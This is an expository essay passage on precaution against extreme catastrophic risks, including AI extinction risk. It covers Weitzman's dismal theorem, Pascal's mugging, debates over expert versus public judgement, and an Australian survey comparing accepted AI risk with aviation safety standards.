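Unavailability and mass numbing explain only why voters may not demand precautions. Precautions are necessary before the disaster because nobody could recover from it.

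However, people can learn about some disasters without suffering them. Astronomers ruled out collisions with most of the largest asteroids by tracking them, and Wiener recommends learning from near misses. His argument is strongest for a danger that would give no usable warning. Experts disagree about whether AI is such a danger. Some forecasters expect smaller AI disasters to prompt safeguards before a very large one can happen. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation could also come without usable warning, though people would survive it.

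### Precautions that create other dangers

Wiener also limits his own argument because a precaution can involve a *risk-risk trade-off*, in which a measure that reduces one risk increases another, as with the airbags. With extreme risks, both could be catastrophes. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of one catastrophe from 10 in 10,000 to 5, but raises the chance of an equally deadly one from 1 in 10,000 to 7. The combined risk rises from about 11 in 10,000 to 12.

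Precautions against extreme risks can be dangerous themselves, and war is the clearest real example. Stern and Wiener, in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, describe a 2002 United States security strategy that called for attacking potential enemies before their threat was imminent. It placed the burden of proof on "rogue" states, much as a cautious regulator might place it on the maker of a new chemical. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that preventing some extreme risks could require surveillance and policing of everyone. But an authoritarian state could take over such a system.

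In *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a lecture to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Wiener (2010) also warned governments against becoming paralysed by rare risks, because the number of imaginable disasters grows as their probability falls. His examples of neglected extreme risks included financial collapse, asteroids, pandemics and organisms brought back from space, but not AI. A similar list written today would almost certainly include AI, so views about which dangers deserve attention can change within a few years.

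Wiener proposed giving more responsibility to expert bodies at the centre of government. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs already reviews other agencies' proposed rules. Wiener wanted such offices to send back proposals that would do more harm than good and to prompt agencies to act on extreme risks they had neglected.

### What experts know and what the public values

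Sunstein has made the best-known case for relying on experts. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, he and Zeckhauser argue that the availability heuristic can lead people to take too many precautions or too few. A government that followed public opinion would spend too much after a terrorist attack and too little on a disaster nobody remembers. Sunstein wants specialists to estimate the risks and compare the costs and benefits of reducing them. He distrusts precaution as a general rule because precautions create risks of their own, but Wiener counts him among those who support precaution against extreme global catastrophes.

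Slovic, who helped to develop the psychometric model, replies that ordinary people estimate deaths poorly but also care whether those exposed to a risk agreed to it, whether it falls on them fairly and whether they have any control over it. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and co-authors including Slovic argued in a 2006 response to Sunstein that people's fears reflect their views of how society should work, so experts who dismiss the fears as errors may be overruling citizens' values. Sunstein answered that governments should respect people's values but not their factual mistakes.

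Sunstein's answer requires separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about acceptable risk. Suppose two people agree that a technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone this century, but one accepts the risk for the sake of new medicines and the other refuses because the companies building the technology never asked for consent. More research on its dangers would not settle their dispute. But if both would refuse a 1% risk and disagree only about whether the risk is 1% or 0.001%, better evidence could settle the dispute.

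In practice, disagreements about facts are hard to separate from disagreements about values. Kahan's research suggests that people's values influence which facts they believe, and the growing gap between American liberals and conservatives over extinction from AI fits that idea. The same may be true of experts, as company researchers were more likely than others to tell O'Donovan and colleagues that the public worries too much about AI.

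Values also affect how much evidence experts demand before they act. Price illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real one could be fatal, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. Doctors and judges can read evidence equally well and still set different standards because they are trying to avoid different mistakes.

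Older industries have settled some of these choices by setting numerical limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator calls a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Engineers can judge whether a design meets such a limit, but they cannot calculate what the limit should be.

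*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates, rather than leaving them to engineers or companies. Yet the aviation limit it cites as a model came from a consensus among experts. Those experts could also learn from aviation's long record of accidents. AI has no such record in many of its new uses, and none for extinction.

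### How unlikely is unlikely enough

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* dismissed warnings of existential risk from AI as fearmongering and urged attention to present harms. Price responded with his principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He argues that dismissing an extinction risk requires much stronger evidence than taking it seriously, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it. He doesn't claim that the scientists giving these warnings are right.

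Price compares the warnings about AI with those before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts for the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman thought the real chance was about 1 in 100. Price accepts that expertise on AI is less clear-cut, because the *Challenger* engineers had designed the system that worried them, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that most concerns critics.

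For AI that could cause human extinction, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk. That rate is per flight, while extinction risk is measured per year or per century, but the mismatch hardly matters for AI if the experts' estimates are anywhere near right. The superforecasters' median for extinction, 0.38% by 2100, is roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, or 500 times Price's limit if the limit is applied per year. AI experts gave a figure eight times higher, so the risk is large enough to take seriously on either group's estimate.

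The public's estimates are less helpful. College graduates surveyed alongside the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate far above Price's limit when they answered in percentages, but below it when they answered in odds. A government that applied the principle to public opinion could therefore reach either conclusion by choosing the answer format.

A risk can be worth taking seriously without justifying every measure that would reduce it. Price's principle can justify paying for research or safety tests, but a ban has much larger drawbacks, which a government would still need to weigh against the reduction in risk.

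### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that unlikely disasters should influence policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he reviewed 22 climate studies and warned of a small chance that the world would warm by 10°C or even 20°C. He argued that such possibilities could count for more in a cost-benefit analysis than everything likely to happen.

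His argument depends on the *tail* of a probability distribution, the part that covers the most extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, the probability falls quickly as outcomes get worse, and in a fat tail it falls slowly. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, point out that catastrophes tend to have fat tails, so the next one may be far worse than any before it. Weitzman thought fat tails come from a lack of data. Scientists with few observations are uncertain about how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for that uncertainty raises their estimate of the probability of extreme outcomes.

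A simplified example shows what this does to expected loss. Suppose a disaster cuts people's income in half *k* times, so that *k* = 10 leaves them with about a thousandth of what they had. Poorer people value extra money more, so let the value of one extra unit of income quadruple with each halving. The expected value of having that unit after a disaster is then the sum, over every *k*, of

*probability of k halvings × 4ᵏ*.

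In the fat-tailed case below, the probability is 1 in 10*k*³. In the thin-tailed case, it is 1 in 10 × 2^(*k*² − 1).

| Halvings of income | Value of an extra unit | Fat-tail probability | Amount added | Thin-tail probability | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 10 | 0.4 | 1 in 10 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 in 80 | 0.2 | 1 in 80 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,250 | 0.8 | 1 in 168 million | 0.000006 |
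| 10 | About 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 105 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The two tails have the same probabilities for one or two halvings, so someone who had seen only those could not tell which tail was correct. But as worse outcomes are included, the thin-tailed total levels off at about 0.63, while the fat-tailed total grows without limit.

Weitzman's *dismal theorem* generalizes this result. He set a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be. He then proved that, with a fat tail, the amount people should be willing to give up now for a little more security later rises without bound as that limit is relaxed. The answer to a cost-benefit analysis therefore depends mostly on where the analyst sets the limit.

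William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman had exaggerated the danger. According to his argument, as summarised in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017), a climate catastrophe would happen only if the climate were improbably sensitive to emissions, warming did improbably high damage, and scientists and governments stayed improbably complacent as the danger signs appeared. If each condition had an independent 1-in-20 chance, the chance of all three would be 1 in 8,000. In the third condition, Nordhaus assumes that people have time to learn, which Wiener doubts for the most extreme risks.

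Nordhaus also objected that the infinite result requires the value of extra income to rise without limit as people approach having nothing. In the example above, if the value stops rising after five halvings, the fat-tailed total is about 3.7, which is finite but still six times the thin-tailed total. The infinite result therefore depends on a questionable assumption. Weitzman's practical point does not, because unlikely extremes can still account for most of the expected loss when the total is finite. Rendall thinks Weitzman meant only this practical point.

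In his reply to Nordhaus, Weitzman discussed what to do when experts disagree. If one adviser says that a house needs fire insurance and another, equally credible, says that it does not, the owner should not just toss a coin. In Rendall's numerical version, insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 after a fire. The owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the calmer adviser is right and the yearly risk of fire is 1 in 10,000, and a 40% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The weighted average risk is 0.046%, so the insurance is worth $230 a year, and the owner should buy it even though the calmer adviser is more likely to be right.

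### Probabilities that anyone can invent

If small probabilities of enormous losses can decide policy, people may be able to control policy by inventing threats. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy the world unless the government pays $1 billion. An official who thinks the threat has a one-in-a-million chance of being real must count it as 8,000 expected deaths. If that isn't enough, the stranger can claim that trillions of future lives are also at stake. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth trying to believe in God.

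Nordhaus warned that people who accepted the dismal theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" and might even start wars to prevent barely visible threats in the distant future. If a catastrophe were infinitely bad, the theorem would give no guidance. High emissions might destroy civilisation, but so might emission cuts, if they caused a depression that brought militarists to power and led to nuclear war. Any chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite, so the two policies would be equally bad.

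Rendall avoids this problem by treating the loss as enormous but finite. Probabilities then matter again, and cutting emissions is much less likely to cause ruin than raising them. He thinks that for most actions, people have no more reason to fear disaster from acting than from doing nothing, so the far-fetched scenarios on each side roughly cancel out. He would reserve special precautions for a few dangers with a well-understood cause, such as climate change and nuclear war. Price relies on experts to screen out absurd claims and adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities that researchers give are far from tiny.

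These replies deal with the stranger, but not with a respected expert whose estimate rests on judgement alone. Averaging experts' estimates, as in the insurance example, gives the most alarmed experts great influence. If an official gives a 1% chance to the view that extinction is certain, the average cannot fall below 1%, whatever everyone else thinks. The average therefore depends on who counts as an expert.

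### Who decides what an extreme risk is

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have both worked on extreme risks, argue that a small and unrepresentative group has defined the field. In their view, the field's most influential writings combine three uncommon beliefs: that people should try to become more capable "posthuman" beings, that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly more than the present.

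These beliefs affect what counts as a risk. Under Bostrom's widely used definition, an existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major technical progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of even philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the second belief. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their money comes from very rich donors.

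Cremer and Kemp worry that people with the same values will choose which risks everyone else must run, though they do not claim that unpopular values are wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but his book *The Precipice* recommends research on safe advanced AI rather than stopping or delaying its development. Someone who accepted Ord's estimate could easily prefer to stop development.

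One answer is that these scholars only study risks and do not make policy. Cremer and Kemp reply that a report by the UN Secretary-General and a speech by a British prime minister have already drawn on the field's ideas, and that some scholars seek such influence. Ord answers that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time to decide what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp counter that people cannot know which futures to protect until they have some idea of which ones are worth having.

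A better answer is that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, whatever they think of posthuman life. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this, and suggest studying the causes of mass death separately from what an ideal future would be. Wiener's argument still holds when the two are separated, as do forecasts that count deaths. Grace and colleagues' survey fits this approach less well, because people may disagree about what permanent "disempowerment" means and how bad it would be.

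Unrepresentative experts can also be right about facts. Astronomers aren't typical of the public, but anyone with a good telescope can check the orbits they calculate. Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI that way, so the estimator's assumptions matter more. Cremer and Kemp suspect that AI ranks above climate change in this field partly because nobody can yet rule out speculative ways it might kill everyone, whereas data limit such speculation about climate change. Price could reply that being unable to rule out a disaster is a reason not to ignore it, which supports investigating AI but doesn't show that it is a greater danger than climate change.

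### How much AI risk Australians would accept

Cremer and Kemp want the public to have more say over which risks are worth taking. A survey of 933 Australians suggests that people are not indifferent to extreme risks, so giving them more say need not mean less precaution. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The survey's technical report is dated November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

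Noetel compares this standard with forecasts of AI catastrophe. Flying carries a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight and kills about 150 people a year. He says forecasts from forecasters with proven records imply that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher, and forecasts from AI experts imply that it is 30,000 times higher. His article does not show the calculation, but 4,000 times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, which matches his comparison to five full Dreamliners crashing every day.

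The medians from the 2022 tournament come close to reproducing both figures. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. Suppose extinction would kill 8 billion people and any lesser catastrophe 800 million. Over 75 years, the expected loss is

*(0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 800 million) ÷ 75 = about 590,000 deaths a year*.

That is about 3,900 times the deaths from flying. The same method gives very different answers for other estimates of the risk:

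| Source of estimate | Estimate used | Expected deaths a year | Compared with aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% catastrophe, including 0.38% extinction, by 2100 | 590,000 | 3,900 times |
| AI experts | 12% catastrophe, including 3% extinction, by 2100 | 4.2 million | 28,000 times |
| Evan Hubinger | 10% extinction within ten years | 80 million | 530,000 times |
| College graduates, answering in odds | 1-in-30-million extinction by 2100 | About 4 | 0.02 times |

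The "4,000 times" figure is therefore one group's opinion expressed in deaths, not a measurement of AI's danger. The choice of experts can also determine whether the estimated risk exceeds an existing safety limit. Spread over 8 billion people, the superforecasters' figure gives each person about a 1-in-13,500 yearly risk of death, just under the British limit for nuclear plants. The AI experts' figure gives each person a risk of about 1 in 1,900, about five times that limit.

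The comparison also depends on measuring risk in deaths per year. If a billion people each used AI once a day, 590,000 deaths a year would be about one death per 600,000 uses, only 50 times the risk of a flight. But people choose to board a plane, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never used AI. A per-use standard would leave out this lack of consent, which Slovic considers important.

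The 94% may also have been thinking of a medical program or a self-driving car, rather than extinction, when they heard "AI systems", and they could say they expected high safety without giving anything up for it. Noetel is not a neutral observer of the experts, since MIT Sloan lists him as a co-author of the Delphi study, which also found AI risks well above the level that safety standards usually allow.

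The survey's questions about trade-offs are better evidence of what people value, because respondents were given the probabilities and had only to say what they would accept. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The choices were hypothetical, and people might answer differently if a delay meant losing a job or going without a medical treatment. But the median estimates of superforecasters and AI experts are both above 1%, so the half who refused that risk would find it too high whichever group was right.
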